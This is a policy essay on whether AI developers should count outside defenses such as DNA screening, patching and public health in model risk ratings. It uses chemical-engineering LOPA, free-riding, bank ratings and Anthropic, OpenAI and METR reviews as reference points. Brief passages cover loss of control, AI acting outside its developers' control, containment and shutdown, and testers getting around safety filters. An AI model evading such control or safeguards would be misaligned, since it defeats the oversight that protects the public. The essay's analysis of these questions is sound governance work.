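Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to choose other baselines and warn against assuming that a closed release is safer. But a company rating its own closed model is answering a different question, which is how much risk the model poses regardless of how it is released. It can use their steps about defenses without subtracting a baseline.

Counting outside defenses is separate from subtracting the risk that exists without AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose that with screening and public health in place, the yearly risk is 0.2% without AI and 0.8% with the model, so the model adds 0.6 percentage points. Without screening, the figures are 0.4% and 1.6%, and the model adds 1.2 points. Screening halves both the absolute and the marginal risk, so a company can give credit for it in either kind of rating.

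Critics of marginal risk mostly object to the subtraction. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the general approach sensible but examines clauses like OpenAI's on relaxing safeguards after a competitor's release. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept as an excuse for unacceptable risks. Neither objection applies to the third step, which concerns defenses, not competitors' models.

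Open and closed developers also differ in what they can do when an outside defense fails. Kapoor and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights, and that developers of open models can't by default see how people use them. Open models therefore depend mostly on outside defenses, and their developers can do little if those fail. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards when, say, a large DNA supplier stops screening. Relying on outside defenses is safer for closed models, as long as the developer notices the failure and nobody has stolen the weights. But counting those defenses in the rating is also less necessary, because the developer has safeguards of its own to strengthen.

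Developers also have a reason to avoid testing their own models thoroughly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay. If companies build the most powerful attacks they can with their models and the attacks work, they must admit that they are knowingly releasing dangerous tools. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it is "much better for them to not find out in the first place", so they wanted outsiders to lead such tests. A company has the same reason to avoid bad news when it estimates how well other people's defenses would stop attacks made with its model.

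### Adapting while a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines more exactly what an outside defense changes. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Because this definition holds the capability and its spread fixed, any reduction must come from changes elsewhere in society.

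"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five stages: development of a capability, its diffusion, its use, an initial harm, and the wider impact. Adaptation can act at the last three. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, for instance by restricting access to something the attacker needs, as DNA screening would. Defense lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For an attack on the power grid, avoidance could mean treaties for prosecuting cyberterrorists, defense could mean AI tools that find and patch flaws, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals.

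Bernardi and colleagues think society will have to rely more on adaptation as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. More developers will be able to build risky models, and some will skip safeguards while others will have their model weights stolen. Safeguards also block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder scientists working on disease.

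If Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation is right, a forecast of harm that ignores adaptation is wrong. But that definition holds the capability fixed, and company thresholds mostly measure capability. Better screening would therefore be a reason to lower an estimate of residual risk, but not to move a model out of OpenAI's High category in biology. They compare adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change. A country that builds sea walls can expect less flood damage, but its emissions don't change. A developer could likewise publish an unchanged capability rating next to a forecast that counts outside defenses.

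They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and the last step of their proposed cycle is to check whether a measure worked. They also point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first frontier models with a dangerous ability and the day when almost anyone can get one. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She writes that what once required a world-class computing cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Permanent controls on an ability such as hacking the power grid would have to become more and more intrusive, and would work less and less well.

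Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by briefly delaying the spread of an ability and by forecasting it earlier, partly through trials that measure how much a model helps people do dangerous work. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She says governments and companies should use the time for measures such as better screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and disease monitoring.

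Toner's proposal depends on an early and clear warning. If a developer lowered a biological rating because it expected screening to improve, the people who had to improve it might never learn that they needed to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming (attempts to make a model do harm) to serve as a similar early warning. Credit for outside defenses therefore fits both approaches best when it appears in a forecast published after the warning and leaves the capability rating unchanged.

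The buffer may also be short. Toner writes that open models follow closed ones after "months or years", while Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 reply, put the gap at a few months at most. A defense that takes two years to build would be ready too late to count toward the rating of a model released today. Toner adds that the buffer might not be enough even if everyone used it well.

She does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that hardened infrastructure would also protect against a misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that control without alignment would be enough, and their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly. So the case for counting outside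 defenses is weaker for loss of control than for misuse.

### Incentives and access for defenders

Supporters of counting outside defenses can also argue that if ratings ignore better defenses, developers have no reason to pay for them. If DNA screening lowered a model's rating, a developer that paid for it might release the model sooner or with fewer restrictions. This incentive is weakened because the screening would also lower the ratings of competitors that paid nothing. A company could strengthen the incentive by giving credit only for defenses it had helped build, but the credit would then no longer measure risk, since a defense stops attacks no matter who paid for it.

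A high rating may also keep a useful model away from defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that if developers made language models useless for finding bugs in critical systems, defenders would lose that help while determined attackers trained their own tools. The restrictions would slow the repairs that make the model less dangerous.

OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) makes a developer's version of this argument. The company thinks advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide, and it wants to equip trusted defenders before attackers catch up, an approach it calls "controlled acceleration". Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted users more capable and less restricted models, in tiers based on trust, need and how many others the user protects. Small hospitals and water utilities often can't run such models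 themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies and government-supported programs.

The plan does not mention lowering a model's risk rating, and OpenAI can carry it out while keeping the rating high. Its rules require stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or less restricted models. Defenders get access because OpenAI has checked who they are. This answers much of the worry about withheld models, but it doesn't help defenders who fail the vetting or never hear of the program.

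Counting outside defenses could matter more to ordinary users. OpenAI says that if risk rises after a release, it will tighten its default settings by blocking more strictly, lowering quotas or removing access. It gives no rule for relaxing those settings once defenders have fixed the flaws a model can find.

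## The case for rating a model as if outside defenses were absent

Someone who favors stand-alone ratings can agree that DNA screening, patches and hospitals stop attacks, and still object to a developer counting them in its model's rating. A developer can't repair a defense that it doesn't run. Safety engineers in the chemical industry also refuse to count some protections that plainly help. A company whose risk rating falls because of other people's defenses benefits from them without paying for them.

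### A defense the developer can't repair

When a filter on a closed model starts letting dangerous answers through, the developer can retrain it and restrict access in the meantime. If a DNA supplier stops checking orders, the developer may never find out, and it has no authority to make the supplier resume. Outside defenses are also harder to test. A developer can attack its own filters every day, but to test a supplier it would have to order dangerous sequences from a company that may not have agreed to the test.

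Some defenses also take a long time to rebuild. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, warns that governments can't improvise disease surveillance, stockpiles or response capacity once a crisis has begun, because each needs years of preparation. It also calls for binding reviews after major biological incidents, because institutions keep forgetting what they learned from the previous one. A developer that counted on good preparedness at release might find that much of it had decayed by the time of an attack.

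A model can also outlast the defense. In the invented chain, the yearly risk is 0.8% with screening and 1.6% without it. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and people use the model for five years. The table gives the total expected number of catastrophes over those five years.

| Screening over the five years | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|
| Works throughout | 0.040 |
| Has a 20% chance of ending at the close of each year | 0.053 |
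| Ends after two years | 0.064 |
| Is absent from the start | 0.080 |

A developer that took full credit for screening would have forecast 0.040. If screening ended after two years, the true figure would be 60% higher, and the developer couldn't take the weights back.

The second row gives the best reply to this argument. A forecaster who doubts that screening will last can include that doubt in the estimate and still give screening about two-thirds of the credit it would get if it were certain to last. The stand-alone figure of 0.080 is accurate only if screening stops on the day of release. Doubt about a defense's future therefore justifies reducing its credit but not eliminating it. The reply's weak point is the 20%, which is invented. A developer would need some basis for its own number, and a company eager to release a model has a motive to choose a low one.

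Developers don't fully control their own safeguards either. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 forum post, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI wrote after conceding that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Their argument for safety then depended on blocking dangerous answers and on keeping the weights away from extremists, since anyone with the weights can easily disable the safeguards. The blogger doubted several of the security claims. Anthropic's security standard, for example, made an exception for insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. This was one blogger's assessment, and companies have changed their security since, but their safeguards still depend on keeping the weights secret.

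A developer may need outside help even to protect its own weights from the most capable attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February post explaining the policy's rewrite, cites a report by the research organization RAND. RAND considers security against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it will take help from the national security community. If developers could count only protections they fully control, they would have to exclude some of their own.

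The control argument still holds, but only as a matter of degree. A developer usually has logs of how people use its closed models, staff who watch for safeguard failures, and the power to withdraw the model. With an outside defense, it can at most withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it has none of these forms of control, so the argument is strongest there.

### How chemical engineers decide what counts

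Chemical engineers faced a similar question decades ago, when they had to decide which protections to count in judging whether a process was safe enough. Their method is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The standard textbook is *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. It describes how companies used to settle the number and strength of protections partly by subjective arguments and emotional appeals, and occasionally by who was loudest or most persistent. Several companies independently developed more objective methods during the 1990s, and in 1998 CCPS assembled a team to write up industry practice. The method has been in general use since the textbook appeared, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell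 are two of the method's originators, and Dowell chaired the textbook committee.

An analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and estimates how often the event that starts it will happen. The analyst then multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed, and compares the result with the company's limit. The figures are rough, usually to the nearest power of ten. Suppose the cooling on a tank fails once in ten years, a relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred, and an operator misses the alarm one time in ten. The tank then bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in ten thousand years.

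This is the same arithmetic as in the chain for a biological attack, but LOPA has strict rules about what may enter it. An analyst may give credit only to an "independent protection layer". Primatech, a process safety firm, lists the minimum requirements as effective, independent and auditable:

- An effective layer can keep this particular scenario from ending in the accident. The same device may therefore qualify in one scenario and fail in another.
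- An independent layer still works whatever started the scenario and whatever happens to the other layers. If a power cut both stops the cooling and silences the alarm, the alarm earns nothing.
- An auditable layer is one that somebody can check, through inspections, tests and records.

*Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, a conference paper listed by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, observes that engineers normally confirm the first two requirements during the analysis but often ignore the third, auditability, until someone has to carry out an audit, if anyone ever does.

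*Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives a longer list of seven attributes, including protection against unauthorized changes and "management of change", a formal process in which the company reviews, documents and approves a modification before making it. The textbook also has a section headed "Will the IPLs Remain in Place?", and AI developers should have the same worry about DNA screening.

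Emergency response in the surrounding community normally receives no credit. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a post on a forum for automation engineers, explains that evacuation and sheltering start only after the release, that too many variables affect how well they work, and that they don't protect the people inside the plant. A forum post is weak evidence of an industry's practice, but its reasons fit the requirements above, because nobody can confidently say whether an evacuation will fail one time in ten or one time in a hundred.

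The same post gives a plant's own firefighters and evacuation facilities no credit, for the same reasons it gives none to outside defenses. Some protections that act after a release, such as dikes that hold a spill, can earn credit if they are properly designed and maintained. Chemical engineers want to know how often a protection will fail and to be able to check, regardless of who owns it or when it acts.

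### Whether the precedent fits AI

Hospitals and outbreak response closely resemble community emergency response. They act after the release, and their success depends on the pathogen, the speed of detection, the supply of drugs and the public's behavior. An analyst who followed LOPA would give them no credit in a rating. Better air filtration in buildings, which Anthropic also recommends to governments, is more like a dike, since it works before anyone has noticed an outbreak. The analyst could give it some credit for the buildings that have it, though it could hardly stop a pandemic alone.

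DNA screening acts before the attack, so the objection to evacuation doesn't apply, and LOPA would not exclude screening on principle. But Bridges and Dowell also distrust conditional modifiers, and that objection does apply. These modifiers are probabilities that lower the estimated harm but don't describe a protection that anyone maintains, such as the chance that a flammable leak ignites or that a worker is standing nearby. Analysts can't periodically validate such figures, and plants often fail to notice changes that affect them. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a welding permit issued when no flammable material is present. Operating conditions then change, and a release reaches the sparks. They recommend assuming that a leak will ignite.

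In the invented chain, the 0.5 figure for obtaining materials looks more like a conditional modifier than a relief valve. The AI developer doesn't test this estimate about the world, and no one has to tell the developer when it changes.

But many engineers disagreed with Bridges and Dowell. When CCPS proposed a book on conditional modifiers around 2010, the two recommended against it, but other committee members, whose companies already used the modifiers, overruled them. Bridges then joined the writing committee, mainly to insert warnings about misuse. The companies reasonably argued that leaving out a real probability overestimates the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for realistic settings.

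Analysts still differ widely in the probabilities they assume. When the pressure in a vessel reaches one and a half to two times what it was designed for, some clients of Bridges and colleagues assume a 1% chance that it bursts. Bridges and colleagues usually assume that it will burst, and occasionally use 10%. Two competent analysts can therefore differ by a factor of 100 on the same vessel, even though steel is well understood and the field has decades of records. Analysts estimating how often a terrorist would fail to buy DNA would probably differ at least as much. Bridges and colleagues also report that some analysts use modifiers just to make a calculation meet the company's limit.

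They told companies to drop the modifiers and also to reset their limits for tolerable risk, to one in ten thousand a year for accidents that kill several people and one in a thousand for a single death. If an AI company set its threshold assuming ordinary defenses, as Meta did when it assumed targets with typical security, and then switched to stand-alone ratings without changing the threshold, it would restrict models it had meant to allow. Supporters of stand-alone ratings should therefore propose new thresholds too.

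Bridges and colleagues do use selected modifiers when someone can validate them in the field. They also sometimes replace a modifier with a layer. For example, if a spill would reach an ignition source only if a dike failed, they assume the spill ignites, then credit the dike as a layer that fails one time in a hundred, provided it meets the requirements. An AI developer could similarly replace "half of attackers can't get the materials" with a named group of suppliers and a measured failure rate, although the credit would need conditions.

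Independence is harder to satisfy. In LOPA, the event that starts the accident must not weaken the layer. In a misuse scenario, the starting event is an attacker using a capable model, and the model may weaken the defense. Screening fails the requirement if the model helps the attacker disguise an order, but may pass if the model only gives advice on growing cultures.

Software patching has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic wants governments to equip cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of reported flaws, with a turnaround of under seven days, because it expects frontier models to find flaws faster than the present system can handle. If that forecast is right, the models that create the danger also overload the defense, and a patching rate measured before their release is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Models can also help defenders write patches,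 as Anthropic notes when it asks for more research on AI-assisted patching, so the rate could rise or fall. LOPA has no good way to handle a layer that the hazard might strengthen.

Attacks also differ from accidents like a corroded pipe, because an attacker looks for weak points, such as a supplier that doesn't screen.

### Free-riding and the weakest supplier

Free-riding means benefiting from a defense without helping to pay for it. Suppose a defense costs 6 to build and is worth 4 to each of three developers, perhaps because a catastrophe involving any model would bring lawsuits and harsh regulation for all of them. Together they would gain 12 for a cost of 6. The table shows each developer's net gain, assuming those who pay split the cost equally.

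| Who pays | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| One developer | −2 | 4 |
| Two developers | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | – |

No developer will build the defense alone, because it would lose 2. All three are better off if they share the cost, but a developer that expects the other two to build it gains 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining. They could solve this with a contract under which nobody pays unless all three do. Staying out would then mean no defense, so each would prefer to pay its share of 2.

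Anthropic describes AI risk in similar terms. It says it rewrote its policy in 2026 because of "a collective action problem", in which the overall level of risk depends on the actions of multiple developers and no developer can keep it low alone. Anthropic was writing about safeguards. In 2025, Google DeepMind likewise described its own protective measures as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said their adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. If developers hesitate to act alone on safeguards that they control, they have even less reason to pay alone for defenses that also protect their competitors.

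How bad the problem is depends on how contributions combine. Contributions to some shared defenses add up, so each extra respirator in a stockpile protects one more nurse whatever anyone else buys. Other defenses depend on the best single effort. One good vaccine can protect everyone even if nine other programs fail, and a single rich developer might pay for it.

DNA screening is closer to the opposite case, in which protection is only as good as the weakest provider. Suppose that nine of ten suppliers each turn away 95% of dangerous orders and the tenth turns away none. An attacker who picks a supplier at random fails 85.5% of the time, but one who knows about the tenth supplier always gets the material. If developers paid to raise the nine good suppliers from 95% to 99%, the informed attacker would still succeed every time. Raising the tenth supplier to 95% would stop 95% of both kinds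 of attacker.

Real attackers fall somewhere between the two. If half of them found the unscreened supplier, screening would stop about 43%. A capable model could help more of them find that supplier. So voluntary contributions from developers do little unless they reach the supplier that least wants to screen, and a legal requirement may do more than a large donation. Anthropic asks governments for a requirement that covers both DNA suppliers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

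This doesn't yet show that a model's rating should ignore outside defenses. A stand-alone rating doesn't get the defense built, because the defense is still worth 4 to each developer. But a rating that gives credit for outside defenses lets a developer use up the benefit of a defense that others paid for.

Suppose a policy allows release only if the yearly risk is below 1%. Without screening, the model in the invented chain poses a risk of 1.6%, so the developer must add a safeguard that halves the attacker's chance of success in production, which lowers the risk to 0.8%. Governments and DNA companies then pay for screening that stops half of all attempts to get materials. If the developer may take credit for screening, it can remove its safeguard and still report 0.8%, which leaves society no safer than before the screening. Under a stand-alone rating, the developer would have to keep the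 safeguard, and the risk would fall to 0.4%.

Some of that gain may still be worth giving up. If screening reduces risk as much as the safeguard does and burdens scientists less, replacing the safeguard could leave people better off. The public might prefer a more useful model at 0.8% risk to a more restricted one at 0.4%. But under a rule that allows credit for outside defenses, the developer makes this choice alone and gets much of the benefit, while the people who paid for screening may have expected it to make them safer.

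There is some evidence that strict requirements make developers work harder on their own safeguards. Anthropic reports that it developed better classifiers for blocking chemical and biological weapons content because it needed them to meet the standard in its earlier policy. This is a company's account of its own success, but the pressure would plausibly have been weaker if Anthropic could have met part of the standard by citing DNA suppliers' screening.

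The same post gives less support for using a high rating to warn others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that this mostly didn't happen. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Government action was slow, although California, New York and the European Union did begin to require safety frameworks. A stand-alone rating can keep pressure on the developer even if it doesn't lead anyone else to build a defense.

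### Tying credit to contributions

Credit could also discourage free-riding if only developers that pay for a defense can claim it. In the example of the three developers, credit for the defense might be worth a further 5 to a developer, because it can release its model sooner. The table shows one developer's net gain under this assumption, depending on what the others do.

| Others who pay | This developer pays | Stays out, everyone gets credit | Stays out, only payers get credit |
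|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Two | 7 | 9 | 4 |

If everyone gets credit, a developer will build the defense when nobody else does, but it would much rather wait for someone else to build it. If only developers that pay for the defense get credit, paying is better in every row, as long as the credit is worth more than 3 with these numbers. Under such a rule, the free-riding argument would support giving credit.

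If a developer's contribution to outside defenses improved its model's rating, two identical models would get different ratings when only one developer had contributed. One solution is to publish the same stand-alone rating for both and give the contributor some other advantage, such as a quicker review. The regulator would also have to scale the advantage to the contribution, so that a small contribution couldn't earn a large advantage, and stop several developers from each claiming credit for the whole of one defense.

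Anthropic's earlier policy contained a rough version of the idea, pairing a looser standard with a duty to act on the shared problem. Until February 2026, the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection, but promised in that case to "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. Under the current version, the company only has to describe its advocacy when it relies on comparisons with competitors. Neither version covers outside defenses, but a similar clause could require a developer that counts DNA screening to show what it has done to extend that screening.

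Free-riding among developers also matters less if someone else has a strong reason to pay for defenses. Anthropic points out in its proposals that better surveillance and stockpiles also protect against natural outbreaks and terrorism that doesn't use AI. If the defense in the example were worth 20 to a government, the government would build it for 6 whatever the developers did. The remaining question would be whether developers that increase the need for it should share the cost.

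### What developers have contributed and asked for

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic answers that question mostly by turning to governments. One part of the framework sets out duties for large AI developers, and the other lists investments in society's resilience against biological attacks and cyberattacks, "wherever the capability originates".

For biology, the list includes surveillance that can spot unfamiliar pathogens, reusable respirators for essential workers, capacity to make vaccines quickly, and research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. For cybersecurity, Anthropic wants governments to pay for engineers to help water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals, to set binding schedules for patching critical infrastructure, and to keep a reserve of the hardware that power grids and water systems would need after a destructive attack.

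Governments would pay for most of this, while DNA suppliers and infrastructure operators would bear the cost of new rules. The framework doesn't specify how much AI developers should contribute. It suggests that developers might finance independent evaluators through a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depends on one company, but it proposes no such fund for outside defenses. A common fund is one way to solve the problem in the three-developer example, because every developer would have to pay.

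OpenAI's access program for vetted defenders and Meta's security tools are contributions in kind. They help, but their value is hard to compare with a payment, and they don't reach DNA suppliers that refuse to screen orders.

Anthropic's proposals also keep outside defenses separate from risk ratings. Each developer would report the risk that remains after "the safety mitigations the developer has in place", and a government evaluator would consider threat models, the model's capabilities and the developer's safeguards. Neither assessment lists outside defenses. This is close to a stand-alone rating, although a developer could still assume ordinary screening when it describes the threat. Anthropic advocates stronger outside defenses without asking that they lower anyone's rating, so its advocacy doesn't depend on getting credit for them.

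For loss of control over an AI system, it currently makes little practical difference whether a rating counts outside defenses. Anthropic considers the resilience agenda for this risk less mature than in biology or cybersecurity, and names only research directions, such as ways to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. Until someone builds those defenses, a developer has almost no outside defenses to count.

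## The case for counting only what others have confirmed

Chemical engineers count a protection only if someone can check it. An AI developer could likewise count DNA screening or patching only to the extent that people outside the company have confirmed it works. This would partly satisfy those who want realistic ratings, without asking anyone to trust the developer's own view of other people's defenses.

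### Two figures and an expiry date

Under such a rule, the developer would publish a stand-alone rating of the model and a second rating that counted outside defenses. The second would include only defenses that others had confirmed, with a discount for uncertainty. Credit for a defense would expire on a set date unless someone confirmed the defense again, and the developer would withdraw the credit sooner if the defense weakened. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta contain no such rule. This version is a constructed illustration that borrows from chemical engineering, bank ratings and parts of existing AI policies.

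The invented chain from the first section shows how this would work. Suppose outside testers find that DNA screening stops 30% to 60% of attempts to get materials, but nobody has confirmed anything about public health. The company's policy allows a yearly risk of up to 1.5%. In every row of the table, attackers make 0.1 attempts a year and succeed in production one time in five.

| Rating (invented figures) | Materials obtained | Release not stopped | Yearly risk |
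|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Developer's own estimate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed credit only | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4% |

The confirmed rating uses 30%, the bottom of the testers' range, and does not count public health. It narrowly meets the limit, while the stand-alone rating does not.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify using the bottom of the range. The yearly risk is proportional to the materials factor, so a forecaster who thinks every value between 30% and 60% is equally likely should use the middle, 45%, which gives 1.1%. The reasons for using 30% instead are practical. A developer can choose which tests to cite, and underestimating the risk could lead to deaths, while overestimating it leads to a delay or some extra safeguards. Using the low figure also gives the developer a reason to pay for larger tests. If a larger test narrowed the range to between 45% and 55%,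 the credit would rise to 45% and the rating would fall from 1.4% to 1.1%.

Discounting each defense separately can still make the risk estimate too low, because defenses may fail together. Suppose two defenses each halve the risk when they work, and each has a 50% chance of having failed. If the failures are unrelated, the expected risk is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56% of the original. If the defenses always fail together, for example because one budget cut would disable both, the risk is equally likely to be 25% or 100% of the original, so the expected risk is 62.5%.

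An expiry date is useful because it takes effect even if nobody notices that a defense has failed. How fast the credit should shrink is open to argument. If screening has a 20% chance of ending each year, an accurate forecast would lower a 30% credit to 24% after one year without a new test and to about 19% after two. Dropping the credit to zero after twelve months would exaggerate the risk, but it would push the developer to get the defense tested again.

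When the credit ends, the rating in the example returns to 2%, above the limit. The developer would need a safeguard ready to switch on, such as one that halves the attacker's chance of success in production and brings the risk down to 1%. A company that has published its model's weights can't add such a safeguard, so it could not safely rely on credit that might expire.

Early withdrawal also depends on somebody telling the developer, so whoever confirmed the defense would have to keep monitoring it and announce any changes.

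A company or regulator would still have to decide which rating the limit applies to. If it applies to the second rating, the developer can release the model at 1.4% without the extra safeguard. If it applies to the stand-alone rating, the developer must add the safeguard, which lowers the two ratings to 1% and 0.7%, and the second rating only informs the public. People who worry about free-riding would prefer a limit on the stand-alone rating, while people who worry about withholding useful models would prefer a limit on the second.

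### How agencies rate banks

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, already make a similar distinction. They judge a large bank's own finances, then consider whether a government would rescue it, which can raise the final rating.

The agencies also withdraw this credit. After the financial crisis of 2008, lawmakers in the United States and Europe passed rules meant to let big banks fail without public money, and the agencies reduced the government help they assumed. Some banks' ratings fell even though their own finances had not worsened. An investor could see why by comparing the two assessments, but a single cyber rating from OpenAI or Meta would not let a reader make that comparison.

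The comparison also supports the worry about free-riding. When lenders expect a government to rescue a bank, the bank can borrow more cheaply and has less reason to be careful. Similarly, a developer that may count DNA screening when rating its model's risk has less reason to keep its own filters strict.

The two cases differ in other ways. A rescue moves lenders' losses to taxpayers, whereas DNA screening prevents the loss, so credit for screening is easier to defend when measuring the danger to society. Rating agencies can also check their past ratings against decades of defaults. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a developer could claim too much credit for years without any event to prove it wrong. The agencies' independence is also limited, because the companies they rate usually pay them.

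### Parts of the rule that exist already

Anthropic already describes risk in two ways to account for one outside factor, its competitors' models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both absolute and added risk. A similar promise for outside defenses would require the company, whenever it relied on DNA suppliers or hospitals, to publish a rating without those defenses as well.

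The argument for expiry also appears in work on AI companies' own safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted companies to keep checking that safeguards work, because attackers may find new methods even if the model stays the same. The same reasoning applies to DNA screening. They also wanted each company to state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, so that outsiders could see if it later relaxed the limit.

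All twelve scored below 25% on that criterion. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The two-figure rule needs a numerical limit, and a discount has little effect without one. Anthropic rates its overall risks as "very low" or "low", for example, and thezvi complained that these terms have no strict definition. If a company lowered a rating from "low" to "very low" because of screening, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had credited screening with stopping 30% of attackers or 90%.

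Anthropic has estimated the risk of well-resourced groups developing novel biological weapons. According to the blogger, the company put the chance that a given group makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the group's weapon is then released, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. The totals range from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.02 at the high end). The blogger thought several of these inputs were too low, especially the chance of accidental release.

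The high end of this range is 400 times the low end, so whether screening stops 30% or 50% of attempts would make little difference to the total. Screening could still lower every figure in the range by the same proportion. A developer could then say with some confidence that screening makes a model safer, while remaining very unsure how dangerous the model is with or without it.

### Who could confirm a defense

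Four kinds of organization could vouch for an outside defense, and each lacks something.

| Who confirms | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its own model and users, but not the suppliers | The model | Has a stake in the release |
| AI evaluator | Whatever the developer shares | Dangerous model abilities, rarely hospitals or DNA orders | Depends on its contract and funding |
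| Standards body for the defense | Suppliers' records, if members agree | The defense, rarely the model | Separate from AI developers, but suppliers may run it |
| Government | Can require access by law | Spread over several agencies | Weaker where it runs the defense itself |

A government is least independent in public health, because a health ministry that confirmed the country's readiness for a pandemic would be judging its own work. Its advantage is that it can inspect a supplier that refuses voluntary tests. Governments can also be good at testing developers' own safeguards. According to thezvi, the British government's AI Security Institute seemed much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding ways around the company's filters.

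Two sound reviews, done separately, may still produce a wrong rating. Suppose a standards body places suspicious test orders and finds that DNA suppliers stop half of them, while an AI evaluator confirms that the model gives useful laboratory advice. Both findings are correct, but neither reviewer has tested whether the model can help a customer disguise an order. If it can, and screening then stops only one attempt in ten, the confirmed credit of 50% is five times too large. Outsiders have already placed test orders with DNA suppliers and scored countries on preparedness, but a test can support a model's rating only if it includes people using the model. The evaluator would have to supply the model, and the standards body would have to arrange the orders.

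Anthropic's rules for external review are written for experts in evaluating AI models rather than society's defenses. The company looks for reviewers with significant experience in evaluating dangerous AI abilities, and thinks it particularly important that they know how such evaluations can mislead. A specialist in DNA screening or hospital capacity would probably not qualify. The policy does allow different reviewers to take different parts of a Risk Report according to their expertise, so Anthropic could give a section on screening to a screening specialist if it relaxed the experience requirement.

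Its rules on independence would carry over more easily. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. It would have to add a rule for screening specialists about ties to DNA suppliers.

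Reviewers receive the Risk Report with few or no redactions and have 30 days to comment on its information, its reasoning and any conclusions they dispute. A reviewer could find that Anthropic had described the evidence on screening badly in the report, but would hardly have time to discover that the evidence itself was wrong.

A full external review is required only when a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that outside readers can't judge its conclusions. Relying heavily on an outside defense doesn't make a review necessary. Since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes). It had not requested one of the August report when that report came out.

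### What an outside review found

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) published two versions of its review on May 8, one assessing the report as it stood and one taking account of corrections it expected from Anthropic, and recommended the first to readers.

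The second version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic gave a small METR team unpublished evidence and answered questions in a shared chat channel. METR picked out five main claims and, for each, judged whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It then graded its objections by how much they weakened the conclusion.

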